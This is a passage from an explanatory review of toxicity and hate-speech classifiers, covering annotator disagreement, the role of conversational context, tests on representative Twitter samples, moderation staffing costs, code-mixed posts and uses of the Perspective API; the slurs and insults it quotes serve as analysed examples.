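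Kumar and colleagues then set a Perspective threshold for each participant, to hide the comments that person did not want to see. Personal thresholds matched participants' wishes 68% of the time, compared with 37% for a single shared threshold. Setting a threshold for each age group worked better than any other demographic split, but matched only 44% of the time. People of the same age or religion evidently want different things hidden. The shared threshold was a poor baseline, however, because it hid most of what people were happy to read. Judging by its precision of 35%, a filter that hid nothing would have been right about 60% of the time, so the benefit of personal thresholds is smaller than it looks.

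### What a majority vote removes

Suppose that five annotators label four comments, and that D and E use wheelchairs. The comments and labels are invented:

| Comment | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd rather be dead than in a wheelchair" | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Toxic | Toxic | Harmless |
| "So brave of her to leave the house at all" | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Toxic | Toxic | Harmless |
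| "Us cripples get the best parking" | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Harmless | Harmless | Toxic |
| "Shut up, you useless cripple" | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |

D and E hold a consistent view, which the final column omits. A classifier that learned this column would score perfectly when tested against it, though D and E would reject three of its four labels. Keeping the share of "toxic" votes, as the Civil Comments data does, would show that two people disagreed with the majority on the first comment, but not that the same two disagreed each time. A quality check that removed annotators who often differed from the majority would remove both of them.

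Majority votes can also give one person a great deal of influence. Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) found in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* that one annotator had contributed to 28% of the final labels in HateXplain, which has three annotators per post. If the other two disagreed, that person's vote decided the label.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, measured how good a classifier looks when every annotator's opinion counts. They first had to separate opinions from slips, such as clicking the wrong button. The Civil Comments data includes about 100,000 labels from annotators who saw the same comment more than once. If an annotator departs from their usual answer with probability *p*, two of their answers will differ with probability

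*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

For comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, *r* was 0.291, so *p* was about 0.18. If six out of ten annotators called a comment toxic, and *s* is the share whose usual answer is "toxic", then 0.6 = *s*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*)*p*, so *s* is about 0.65. Removing the slips makes the majority slightly larger, but about a third of the annotators still disagree with it.

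The team then imagined a perfect classifier that always returned the majority's verdict. Its AUC was 1 when tested against majority labels, but fell to 0.734 when tested against each annotator's usual answer, with a recall of 0.49. That recall means that in about half of the cases where an annotator's usual answer was "toxic", most annotators considered the comment harmless. The AUC of a real model, built to a popular design from Jigsaw's competition, fell from 0.973 to 0.726. The same adjustment made little difference to simpler tasks such as classifying everyday images, where a perfect classifier still agreed with 91% of individual judgements.

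The AUC of 0.734 is an upper limit only for classifiers that give a yes or no, though Gordon and colleagues present it as the best that any classifier could achieve. Their hypothetical classifier gives the same answer for a comment that 55% of people find toxic as for one that everybody does. A score that predicted the share of people who find a comment toxic would rank those two correctly and so reach a higher AUC. The limit is therefore more relevant to automatic removal than to ordering a review queue. It may also be somewhat too low. When the team checked their method on comments that the same person had labelled at least three times, it closed only about a quarter of the gap between accuracy measured with slips included and accuracy measured against people's usual answers.

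### Rulebooks and surveys

Whether disagreement between annotators is a problem depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In descriptive annotation, people give their own opinions, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a rulebook whether or not they agree with it, and the dataset records what the rules require.

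The researchers illustrated the difference by giving the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 people. Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when agreement is perfect:

| What the group received | Average agreement between two people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
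| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The middle row is the most useful for dataset builders because many published datasets give annotators little more than a short definition. Annotators given such a definition agreed no more than those asked for their opinions, and both groups were split over much the same posts, so those given only the definition seem to have fallen back on their own views. Röttger and colleagues say that datasets built this way neither survey opinion properly nor apply any one standard.

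A platform that removes posts under its own rules needs prescriptive labels, since its users can reasonably expect the same post to get the same treatment. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends them for a content moderation system. Another advantage is that anyone can read the rules and challenge them. But prescriptive labelling takes a lot of work. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, according to a leak in 2021, and no rulebook covers every case. High agreement also doesn't make the rules fair, since annotators can consistently apply a rule that treats all uses of a dialect word as abuse.

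Descriptive labels suit a political scientist who wants to know which remarks the public finds insulting, or a developer building a filter that readers can adjust. Collecting them requires deciding whose opinions the data should represent and recruiting enough annotators to represent them. The study by Sap and colleagues had a respectable sample of 641 people, but they rated only 15 posts. A dataset with three annotators per comment provides only a very small sample of opinion on each comment, even if it contains thousands of comments.

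Jigsaw's annotation is closer to surveying opinions than to applying rules, because Perspective's scores are meant to predict how readers would perceive a comment. This is a reasonable goal, and a more coherent one than Röttger and colleagues' criticism suggests. The weakness is that the annotators were not chosen to represent the readers of any particular site.

### Disagreement within a community

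One response is to let members of the group that a comment concerns decide whether it is abusive. Reclaimed slurs are the obvious test, because members of a group use them among themselves without hostility, as the drag queens do. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, recruited 21 people through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Each labelled 100 texts containing a slur used against their own community. They said whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, who it was directed at, and whether they would want a moderation system to report the text as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then assuming that the author did not.

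Krippendorff's alpha never exceeded 0.33 for any question in any of the three communities. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the question of whether to report a text by a member of the group. Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to a community is not enough to produce a reliable standard, and that disagreement is part of how communities understand these words. If so, a model that predicts a chosen group's verdict may average the judgments of people who disagree.

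The numbers are low partly for other reasons. Only six to nine people labelled each slur, without training. Some of the texts were not about people, because the slur for women referred to a dog and the one for gay men to British cigarettes. Two people disagreed about a tweet mentioning "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense, but they may have had the same view of the slur in it. No outsiders labelled the same texts, so the study cannot show that members of a community are no better at this than anyone else.

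Annotators often changed their answers when they imagined a different author. For the slur against Black people, the average gap between Perspective's identity attack score and the share of annotators who would report the text was 0.14 when they imagined an author from outside the group and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. Perspective's scores were therefore reasonable when outsiders used the word but far too high when Black people did. For the other two slurs, the imagined author made little difference to the gap.

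Arhin and colleagues tried something similar with ordinary datasets. They relabelled 100 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, 60 of which the original annotators had marked offensive. When they judged whether each post would be acceptable from a member of the group it mentioned, the number marked offensive fell to 46. Three of the researchers did the labelling themselves, so the exact figure matters less than the method, which records an assumption about the speaker that annotators usually leave unstated.

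### The previous comment

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, tested how much it matters whether annotators know what a comment is replying to. They gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia talk pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw each comment alone, and the other also saw the discussion title and the parent comment (the one it replied to). Three people in each group judged every comment.

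The label changed for 13 comments, or 5.2%, and nine of these went from harmless to toxic. The researchers describe this as a small but significant share. It looks larger when set against the number of toxic comments, which can be worked out from their totals:

| | Toxic with the parent comment | Harmless with the parent comment |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic alone | 7 | 4 |
| Harmless alone | 9 | 230 |

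Of the 16 comments judged toxic in context, nine had looked harmless by themselves. A site that relied on labels made without context would have missed more than half of the toxic comments from the start. The counts are very small, though, and context may not explain all the changes. Two groups of three people would disagree about some comments even if both saw the same thing, and the experiment had no second group without context to show how many.

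To test classifiers, the team collected labels for another 20,000 Wikipedia comments, half of them judged with the parent comment and half without. Annotators labeled 1.5% toxic with context and 0.6% without. The team trained several models, some of which also received the parent comment, and tested them all on labels made in context. Context did not consistently improve performance. A BERT classifier had an AUC of 0.76 without it and between 0.73 and 0.75 with it. Adding the parent comment to the text sent to Perspective raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.82, but the difference was not statistically significant.

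This is weak evidence that context is useless to a classifier. Only 1.5% of comments were toxic, so each test set of 2,000 contained about 30 toxic comments, and a real improvement could easily go undetected. The models also had very few examples from which to learn how a parent comment changes the meaning of a reply.

A year later, several of the same researchers argued in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) that comments whose toxicity depends on context are too rare in ordinary datasets to show up in average results. For example, "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile on its own, but the previous comment had asked for the title of a "hell out" movie. The researchers took 10,000 Civil Comments posts, which annotators had originally judged without context, and had five new annotators judge each one with its parent comment.

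The yes-or-no label changed for 5.3% of posts, almost the same as on Wikipedia. The share of annotators who called a post toxic changed for 33.9% of posts, partly because the number of annotators differed. Each post originally had about ten annotators, and if one in ten had called it toxic, five new annotators could not produce exactly the same share.

Context lowered toxicity scores more often than it raised them (24.3% against 9.6%). Xenos and colleagues call this consistent with their earlier work, but the Wikipedia experiments had found the opposite. The sites may differ in what the parent comment makes clear, such as that a news commenter is quoting or joking, or that a Wikipedia editor is being sarcastic. The new annotators, who came from a different pool, may also have been more tolerant than the original ones.

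The team then measured Perspective's error on posts of increasing sensitivity, meaning those with larger gaps between the scores given with and without context. The error rose with sensitivity, but this was almost inevitable, because Perspective had learned from labels made without context and the researchers were selecting the posts where those labels differed most from the in-context labels they treated as correct. On posts with a gap of at least 0.2, Perspective did better when it also received the parent comment. This is better evidence that context can help, but it is not conclusive. Most of the sensitive posts were rated less toxic in context, so adding any calm text that lowered Perspective's score would have reduced the error on them.

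The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that context changed about one label in twenty, and getting those comments wrong has little effect on a model's average performance. Whether those errors matter to a site depends on how it uses the scores. Someone estimating the overall level of abuse on a news site might manage without context, but a moderator deciding whether to suspend a user should read the thread.

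Xenos and colleagues also trained a model to predict which posts were sensitive to context. The model wasn't given the parent comment, but it reached an AUC of 0.80. This works because some replies, such as a bare "NO!!", are obviously incomplete. A moderation tool could use such a model to flag the posts that moderators should read in context, so they wouldn't have to read every thread.

### Datasets with whole threads

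In newer datasets, annotators see more than one previous comment. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) collected English, Arabic, Turkish, Spanish, German and Dutch Reddit threads about major events. Three speakers of each language labelled the test set, which has just under 3,000 comments in sequences of four to ten. They judged whether a comment might be toxic and also wrote down what it implied and about whom.

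One thread concerns Ukrainian refugees who joined a Pride parade in Warsaw. After several exchanges, a user contrasts something universally accepted as a crime with "cultural imperialism". A reader who saw only that comment could not know that the crime is rape, which another user had brought up as a comparison, or that "cultural imperialism" refers to refugees marching for gay rights. Reading the parent comment as well would not be enough, because it does not mention the parade.

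Annotators often disagreed even though they saw the thread. Their agreement (kappa) on whether a comment might be toxic ranged from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish, and it was lower for most of the more detailed questions. Nobody labelled the same comments without the threads, so the dataset can't be used to measure how much the threads helped.

The dataset has other limits as training data. People labelled only the test set, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the best, labelled the 125,000 training comments. GPT-4o also chose the threads by looking for hate speech, so any kind of abuse it tended to miss will be scarce in both the training and test sets. When the researchers compared it with the annotators on 47 English comments, it found no toxic implication in 14 where all three annotators had found one. A classifier trained on its labels would probably miss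 the same kinds of comments.

### Slips, unclear questions and conflicting values

*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argues that trying to minimise disagreement is a gross oversimplification, because disagreement can come from the annotator, the data or the context. Some of it is still error, though, and it would be useful to know how much.

Carelessness seems to explain a minority of the disagreement between annotators. In Gordon and colleagues' study, the perfect classifier's AUC dropped from 1 to 0.697 when every label counted, including slips. Removing the slips raised it to 0.734, recovering about an eighth of the loss. A second method, which estimates slips from patterns across annotators instead of repeated labels, gave 0.806, recovering just over a third. Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests a similar share. Two people giving their own opinions disagreed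 26% of the time, and two people with detailed guidelines disagreed 6% of the time. If both groups were equally careful, slips can account for no more than about a quarter of the disagreement in the first group.

It is harder to tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from unclear questions and how much from conflicting values. Having annotators label the same comments again cannot separate the two, because someone who misunderstands a question may misunderstand it the same way every time. Detailed guidelines cannot separate them either. They make the question clearer, but they also remove disagreement over values, because annotators can follow a rule they think is foolish.

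There is good evidence that unclear questions cause some of the disagreement between annotators. When Kumar and colleagues asked people in a pilot study how they would decide whether a comment was toxic, about 60% mentioned insults, a third mentioned attacks on identity and a fifth mentioned profanity. Two people with the same values could easily label a friendly comment that contains swearing differently if only one thought that "toxic" covered swearing.

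The ToxiREX annotators reviewed their disagreements about the 47 English comments and sorted them by cause. Errors caused disagreements on 2% to 21% of the comments, depending on the question. On some questions, disagreements between answers that were both correct were more common than those caused by errors. For example, one annotator thought a comment about the earthquake in Turkey was about harm to Muslims there, while two thought it was about President Erdoğan's conduct, and the comment mentioned both. Annotators rarely found another's reading indefensible. But the review covered only comments that all three had already agreed were toxic, so it left out the most basic disagreements, which are about whether a comment is toxic at all.

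The best evidence that differing values cause some of the disagreement is the link Sap and colleagues found between annotators' ratings and their separately measured beliefs. Random mistakes would not correlate with a scale of racist beliefs, and a vague question would be equally vague to people at both ends of the scale. But the link was strong only for posts that expressed prejudice. For posts in African American English, the same scale explained less than 1% of the variation in racism ratings, so we cannot assume that conflicting values explain every disputed label.

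A better experiment would have the same people label the same comments twice by their own judgement and twice with a rulebook, and then say which rules they disagreed with. Comparing the repeated labels would reveal careless mistakes. Annotators who changed their answers under a rule they accepted had probably misunderstood the original question, and a dataset builder could fix that with clearer instructions. If they changed their answers to follow a rule they rejected, clearer instructions would only hide the disagreement, and the builder would have to decide whose view the classifier should follow.

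## Tests on representative data: how the use decides whether a classifier works

Even a dataset whose labels everyone accepted could give a misleading picture of a classifier, because datasets usually contain far more abuse than the sites where classifiers run. Suppose that a classifier catches 80% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If those two rates are the same everywhere, its precision depends only on how common abuse is. With prevalence *π*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

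precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

The table applies this formula to 10,000 posts at four levels of prevalence. The first is the average for the datasets in Vidgen and Derczynski's review, the second comes from the Civil Comments data, and the last two are estimates of hate speech on Twitter from the studies described below.

| Prevalence | Abusive posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
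|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2,800 | 130 | 96% |
| 8% | 640 | 184 | 78% |
| 0.7% | 56 | 199 | 22% |
| 0.29% | 23 | 199 | 10% |

The classifier is the same in every row. A developer who tested it on data like the first row's would report that it was almost always right. But if a site where 0.7% of posts are toxic deleted everything the classifier flagged, nearly four out of five deletions would be mistakes. To reach 90% precision on that site with the same recall, the classifier could flag only about one in 1,600 harmless posts, instead of one in 50.

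The two rates also change from one setting to another, so nobody can simply take them from a benchmark and use them in the formula. Labeling a random sample of real posts is expensive, but it is the surest way to find out how well a classifier will work.

### Random tweets from a single day

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, labelled a representative sample of 240,000 tweets, drawn at random from all 375 million posted in 24 hours in September 2022. The sample has 20,000 original tweets in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and another 20,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users mostly write in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). *NaijaHate* (2024) had earlier tested classifiers on representative tweets, but only for Nigeria.

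Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following a detailed rulebook. Attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", counted as hateful. Offensive tweets contained insults, threats or swearing not aimed at a group, as in "Stop spewing rubbish, fool." All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but high agreement is expected when most tweets are plainly neutral. On average 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

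The researchers then tested up to five popular open-source classifiers for each language, Perspective's identity attack score, and two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. They ran each on the random tweets, a sample of the existing academic datasets and the HateCheck test sentences. They measured average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. It averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

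Part of this drop is due to the rarity of hate speech in the random tweets. Ranking posts at random would give an average precision about equal to the prevalence of hate speech, which is 0.7% in the random tweets and much higher in most test sets. The classifiers' 9.4% is about 13 times that baseline. The low figure is still the relevant one for a site with so little hate speech, but it doesn't prove that the classifiers recognise hate less well in real tweets than in test sentences.

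There is better evidence that the benchmarks misled people, which is that they often put the classifiers in the wrong order. These are the average precisions of Perspective and the open-source classifier that did best on the academic data, for two languages:

| Language | Classifier | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | RoBERTuito | 72.6% | 8.2% |
| Spanish | Perspective | 50.9% | 34.1% |
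| Indonesian | DeHateBERT | 90.2% | 3.5% |
| Indonesian | Perspective | 65.5% | 11.1% |

Prevalence cannot explain these reversals, because both classifiers scored the same tweets. A Spanish-language platform relying on the academic results would have chosen a classifier about a quarter as good as the one it rejected. Tonneau and colleagues attribute Perspective's success to its makers' focus on real-world use. The academic results may also have favored the open-source classifiers, because the academic collection combined all the existing datasets for each language, probably including some that these classifiers were trained on.

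Even the best classifiers were not good enough to delete tweets without human review. No threshold in any language or country gave both precision and recall above 50%. The best classifier's average precision was 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

The two language models did worse than the trained classifiers, but the test made it hard for them to do well. The researchers asked each model three times whether a tweet was "hateful" or "non-hateful", without defining the terms, and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. A tweet could therefore get only one of four scores, which is too few to rank 20,000 tweets usefully. Both models were also small, so the result is weak evidence of what larger ones can do.

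### Insults, quotations and political hatred

Many of the false alarms were tweets that annotators had labelled offensive. On average, these made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in a set, and in English, Arabic and Portuguese they outnumbered hateful tweets among the very highest scores. Offensive tweets contain much of the same swearing as hateful tweets and are between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common.

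Whether these count as mistakes depends on what the classifier is for. A newspaper that bans personal abuse would want "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" flagged, but a political scientist counting attacks on minorities would not. The precision figures measure only how well the classifiers find hate speech, so they understate how well the classifiers would work for a site that wants to remove all kinds of abuse.

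Other false alarms would be mistakes for almost any use. Some tweets only mentioned hate speech, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others were replies that might have been hateful, but the annotators could not tell without seeing the rest of the conversation.

The classifiers also tended to miss political hatred. Among the hateful tweets outside the top 1% of scores, political hatred was over-represented in ten of the twelve sets and gender-based hatred in seven. Relatively few datasets cover hatred against political groups, although these groups were the target of 66% of the hateful German tweets.

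Tonneau and colleagues compared the targets of hate covered by existing datasets with those in the random tweets. Classifiers did better where the two matched more closely (correlation 0.76), while the amount of training data made no clear difference. This supports the complaint that dataset builders pay too little attention to use, but the comparison covers only twelve languages and countries. India had the best result, but it also had the most hate speech, and more hate speech raises average precision whatever the datasets cover.

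### A larger sample and a narrower definition

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) took a new sample of 540,000 tweets from the same day. For each language and country, they took 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 chosen in proportion to the likes, replies and shares each received in its first ten minutes. This time annotators followed Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct. On average, 0.29% of the random tweets in the eight languages were hateful, less than half the earlier estimate.

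Most of the difference probably comes from the definition. The later study's annotators looked for attacks on groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion, gender or sexual orientation, but not for attacks on political groups. The German figures fit this explanation well. In HateDay, 1.0% of German tweets were hateful, and about two thirds of those were political. Excluding them leaves about 0.34%, close to the 0.25% found in the later study.

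But politics cannot explain the whole difference. The Indian figure fell from 1.7% to 0.56%, which is lower than the share for religious hatred alone in HateDay, about 0.7% of Indian tweets. Stricter labelling may explain the rest, since the later study's first author checked every tweet that any annotator had called hateful and corrected any wrong labels.

The new labels also changed which classifier did best. In HateDay, a classifier trained on the NaijaHate data had an average precision of 30.9% on Nigerian tweets, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. HateDay's rulebook drew partly on the definition and instructions used to label that classifier's training data. When the tweets were labeled under Twitter's policy instead, Perspective did best, with 5%. These figures are rough, because even the larger Nigerian sample contained only 51 hateful tweets. Still, much of the local classifier's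 lead evidently came from the overlap between HateDay's definition and the one used for its training data, so a platform with different rules could not have counted on that lead.

As before, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall. Perspective was the best of the trained classifiers in all eight languages, with an average precision ranging from 2% in Turkish to 31% in French. The researchers also gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, a definition of hate speech and asked it to classify each tweet. It found most of the hateful tweets but had very low precision. Some of its false alarms may have occurred because the researchers told it that hate speech often includes "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group, whereas the annotators were looking for direct attacks and incitement to violence.

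GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better. But when only 0.29% of tweets are hateful, a model that catches 80% of them must flag no more than about one in 430 harmless tweets for at least half of its flags to be right.

Tests on unrepresentative samples are of limited help here. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight language models on posts sampled by target group. Qwen3-4B detected only 24% of the anti-Muslim hate and 52% of the anti-LGBTQ+ hate. Such low recall would concern moderators, but the study's precision figures do not carry over to a site where hate is rare. *Explain the Flag* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude with models based on Llama. Claude had better precision and recall in English and French, but both flagged too much in Greek, so weaker performance in less common languages is not limited to older classifiers.

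The two Twitter studies do not confirm each other independently, because they share several researchers and use tweets from the same day. The tweets date from 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company and relaxed its rules. The studies cover only text, and they leave out Japanese, the second most common language on Twitter at the time, for lack of an academic dataset. Some results depend on very few tweets, since the larger study's random samples contained only 58 hateful tweets in English and 32 in Portuguese. A newspaper's comment section could have different rules and a very different share of hateful comments, so a classifier's precision there could be higher or lower.

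### The same scores in a reviewer's queue

The classifiers could not reliably separate hateful tweets from the rest, but they tended to give hateful tweets high scores. In the larger study, about half of the hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2%. In a batch of 10,000 tweets, about 29 would be hateful, and 14 or 15 of those would be among the 320 with the highest scores.

A platform that automatically deleted all 320 would remove about 21 harmless tweets for every hateful one. But a moderator reading 100 tweets an hour could check them in a little over three hours and find 14 or 15 hateful tweets. Reading 320 random tweets would take just as long and typically turn up one, so using the scores lets the moderator find about 16 times as many hateful tweets in the same time.

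The other half of the hateful tweets would take much longer to find, because they are scattered among the remaining 9,680. Tonneau and colleagues had estimated this trade-off in the HateDay study. The share of all tweets that moderators have to read is

share to read = recall × prevalence / precision,

so the workload grows quickly as precision falls. Reading the top 1% of tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages and countries. Reading the top 10% would catch 70% to 90% in most of them, but only 40% in Turkish. For English, the top 10% came to 5.1 million tweets a day.

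The benchmarks were therefore most misleading about automatic removal. Someone who saw an average precision of 87% on HateCheck might reasonably have let the classifier delete tweets, but most of the deletions would have been wrong. The same classifier is still useful for triage, because a moderator can leave up the harmless tweets it flags.

Triage has its own drawbacks. A moderator may never see a hateful tweet with a low score, so women and political groups would get less protection if classifiers scored attacks on them too low. Moderators also have to spend their days reading abuse.

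### What enough reviewers would cost

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated such a queue for a whole platform in the 2026 study. They ranked tweets by the hate score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus the number of interactions in the first ten minutes, so popular tweets moved up the queue. Moderators worked down from the top at 100 tweets an hour, with three people reading each tweet. The researchers assumed that the moderators removed every hateful tweet they read, and measured the exposure prevented as the removed tweets' share of all interactions with hateful tweets.

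Popularity matters because most hateful tweets have hardly any audience. Two thirds received no interactions in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% received 80% of the interactions.

To estimate the effect of current staffing, the researchers used the number of moderators the company reported for each language in 2023 and assumed that 31% of their work concerned hate speech. This staffing would prevent an average of 24.5% of exposure across the six languages with figures. English, French and German users would see a real reduction, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users would see almost none.

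More ambitious goals would require many more people. The costs are for all eight languages and are shares of Twitter's revenue in 2021, which was $5.08 billion:

| Goal | People reading each tweet | Tweets read per hour | Moderator positions | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 100 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
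| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 200 | 4,442 | 2.8% |

Reviewing most hateful tweets takes only about a quarter more moderators than preventing most exposure to them. It costs about twice as much, though, because many more of the moderators would have to work in English, where the assumed wage is highest, at $20 an hour.

The researchers compared these costs with the largest fines platforms can face. The 7.9% is below the maximum of 10% of global turnover under Britain's Online Safety Act, but above the European Union's 6%. They consider it fairer to compare each language separately, since no regulator covers all eight. Preventing 80% of exposure would cost 1.3% of revenue for English. For German it would cost about $21 million, and the maximum fine under German law at the time was 50 million euros.

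They conclude that persistent hate reflects "resource allocation, not technical limits". Twitter's record gives this some support. Only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared five months after they were posted, including any that users had deleted themselves. Other things being equal, a hateful tweet was at most a few percentage points more likely to disappear than a harmless one, while a scam was 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than a neutral tweet. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate. Twitter could clearly act against some kinds of content, though scams may be easier to detect.

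But the conclusion is too strong, because the cost depends on the technology. A large reduction in exposure would take about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic, partly because the classifier is worse at ranking Arabic tweets. A better classifier would leave moderators fewer tweets to review.

The cost estimates could also be too high or too low. They assume three readings of every tweet, which may be more than a platform would pay for, but they cover only wages, not management, training or software. Moderators would also miss some hateful tweets, since the study's own annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.50). Finally, the simulation uses ten minutes of interactions to rank a tweet, then counts those same interactions as prevented. This works only if a tweet's later audience is roughly proportional to its early one.

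The comparison with fines is even weaker, because a company deciding how many moderators to hire would consider the fine it was likely to receive, which may be far below the maximum. Any platform that wanted to copy the simulation would also need a new source of scores, because Perspective, which provided the ranking in all eight languages, is closing.

### Posts that mix two languages

A platform can also combine automatic decisions with human review. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, studied a system that allows a post if its hate score is low, flags it if the score is high and sends anything in between to a moderator. They examined whether the decision would change if the same post were written in a mixture of Tamil and English, as many bilingual people write online.

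The researchers trained a classifier on English posts. Using 738 more, they set the two thresholds at 0.031 and 0.80, which sent the fewest posts to moderators while allowing no more than 5% of hateful posts and flagging no more than 10% of harmless ones. They then ran the system on 3,017 other posts in three versions: the English original, a machine-made mixture of Tamil and English, and Tamil.

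| | English | Tamil-English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| All posts sent to a moderator | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |

Mixing the languages changed the decision for about 27% of posts. For example, the system allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" in English but flagged the mixed version. Fewer hateful posts get through when they are mixed, so the system looks safer on mixed posts if only the first row of the table is considered. But moderators would have more than twice as many posts to read, and harmless users who mix languages would be flagged or kept waiting more often than those who write in English.

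One remedy was to compare the decisions on the English and mixed versions of each post and send the post to a moderator whenever they differed. The share of hateful posts that were allowed fell to 0.3%, and the share of harmless posts that were flagged fell to 4.6%, but moderators had to review 35.5% of posts. A real platform would have only the version that the user wrote, so it would have to translate it first. The study did not test how well that would work. It also did not try separate thresholds for mixed posts, which might be simpler.

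The results depend heavily on the classifier. With MetaHateBERT, another classifier, the share of harmless posts flagged rose from 2.9% in English to 43.6% in the mixture. A program generated the mixed versions, and the researchers discarded about a quarter of the candidates because of poor quality or doubtful labels. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues therefore describe the data as a stress test, not an estimate of what happens on a real site.

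The rarity of hateful posts would be a problem even for users who write only in English. If 0.7% of posts were hateful, a classifier that flagged 6.9% of the harmless ones would raise about 685 false alarms in every 10,000 posts, but only 70 posts would be hateful. More than nine flags in ten would be wrong. A limit that allows 10% of harmless posts to be flagged is therefore far too loose for a site that acts on flags automatically.

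### Warnings on a phone keyboard

When a classifier warns people about their own messages, its effect also depends on who receives the warning. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* describes workshops about an imagined phone keyboard. The participants were researchers who study how people use computers, experts on online hate, volunteer moderators, and people who regretted sending toxic messages, with only four or five people in each group.

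Participants thought that warnings could help people who did not realise that a phrase was hurtful, and perhaps those who were writing in anger. They expected warnings to have less effect on people who insult others out of boredom or to impress an audience, and the least effect on organised harassers, who could switch to another keyboard. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would have this limitation, because people who mean to be cruel already know that their words are hurtful.

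A keyboard also lacks information that a platform may have. A moderator described hundreds of people each sending the same woman a few messages a month. A keyboard that checked only one person's messages could not identify this as mass harassment.

Moderators wanted the keyboard to show a simple notice only when there was a problem, so that people would be less likely to compete for high scores. The researchers suggest that the notice use a vaguer word than "toxic", such as "inappropriate", to give abusive users less satisfaction, but acknowledge that this makes the system less transparent. They also warn that if both people know about the keyboard, the recipient of an insult may assume the sender saw a warning and sent it anyway, which could make the insult hurt more.

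The workshops took place in 2021 and 2022 and tested no working product, but Twitter had tried something similar. Katsaros and colleagues (2022), cited in the workshop paper, found that users who saw a prompt before posting deleted 9% of the tweets and revised 22%. Prompted tweets also attracted fewer toxic replies. This is good evidence that warnings can change some people's behaviour. However, users posted about 69% of the tweets unchanged, and the percentages do not show how many of those users were determined to offend and how many had good reason to think the warning was wrong.

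## Perspective API as a research instrument and as a filter for language models

Jigsaw designed Perspective for comment sections. Its documentation, as Rauh et al. summarise it, lists three intended uses: helping human moderators, giving authors feedback and organising comments. Jigsaw also advises against automated moderation. But researchers could use Perspective for free, and many used it for tasks that have little to do with comment sections.

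Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases and sorted the 241 papers they found by what each did with Perspective:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing Perspective, often against other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Studying public debate | 50 |
| Filtering training text | 29 |
| Criticising Perspective | 18 |

In 140 of these papers, researchers relied on the scores for another purpose, such as comparing politicians or ranking language models, so any error in the scores could affect their results.

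The counts are approximate. One team member sorted the papers, and a language model given the same passages chose the same category only 80% of the time, although the team then rechecked every disagreement. The survey also leaves out papers that used Jigsaw's datasets but not its scoring service, so it understates Jigsaw's influence on the field.

### What a score of 0.7 means

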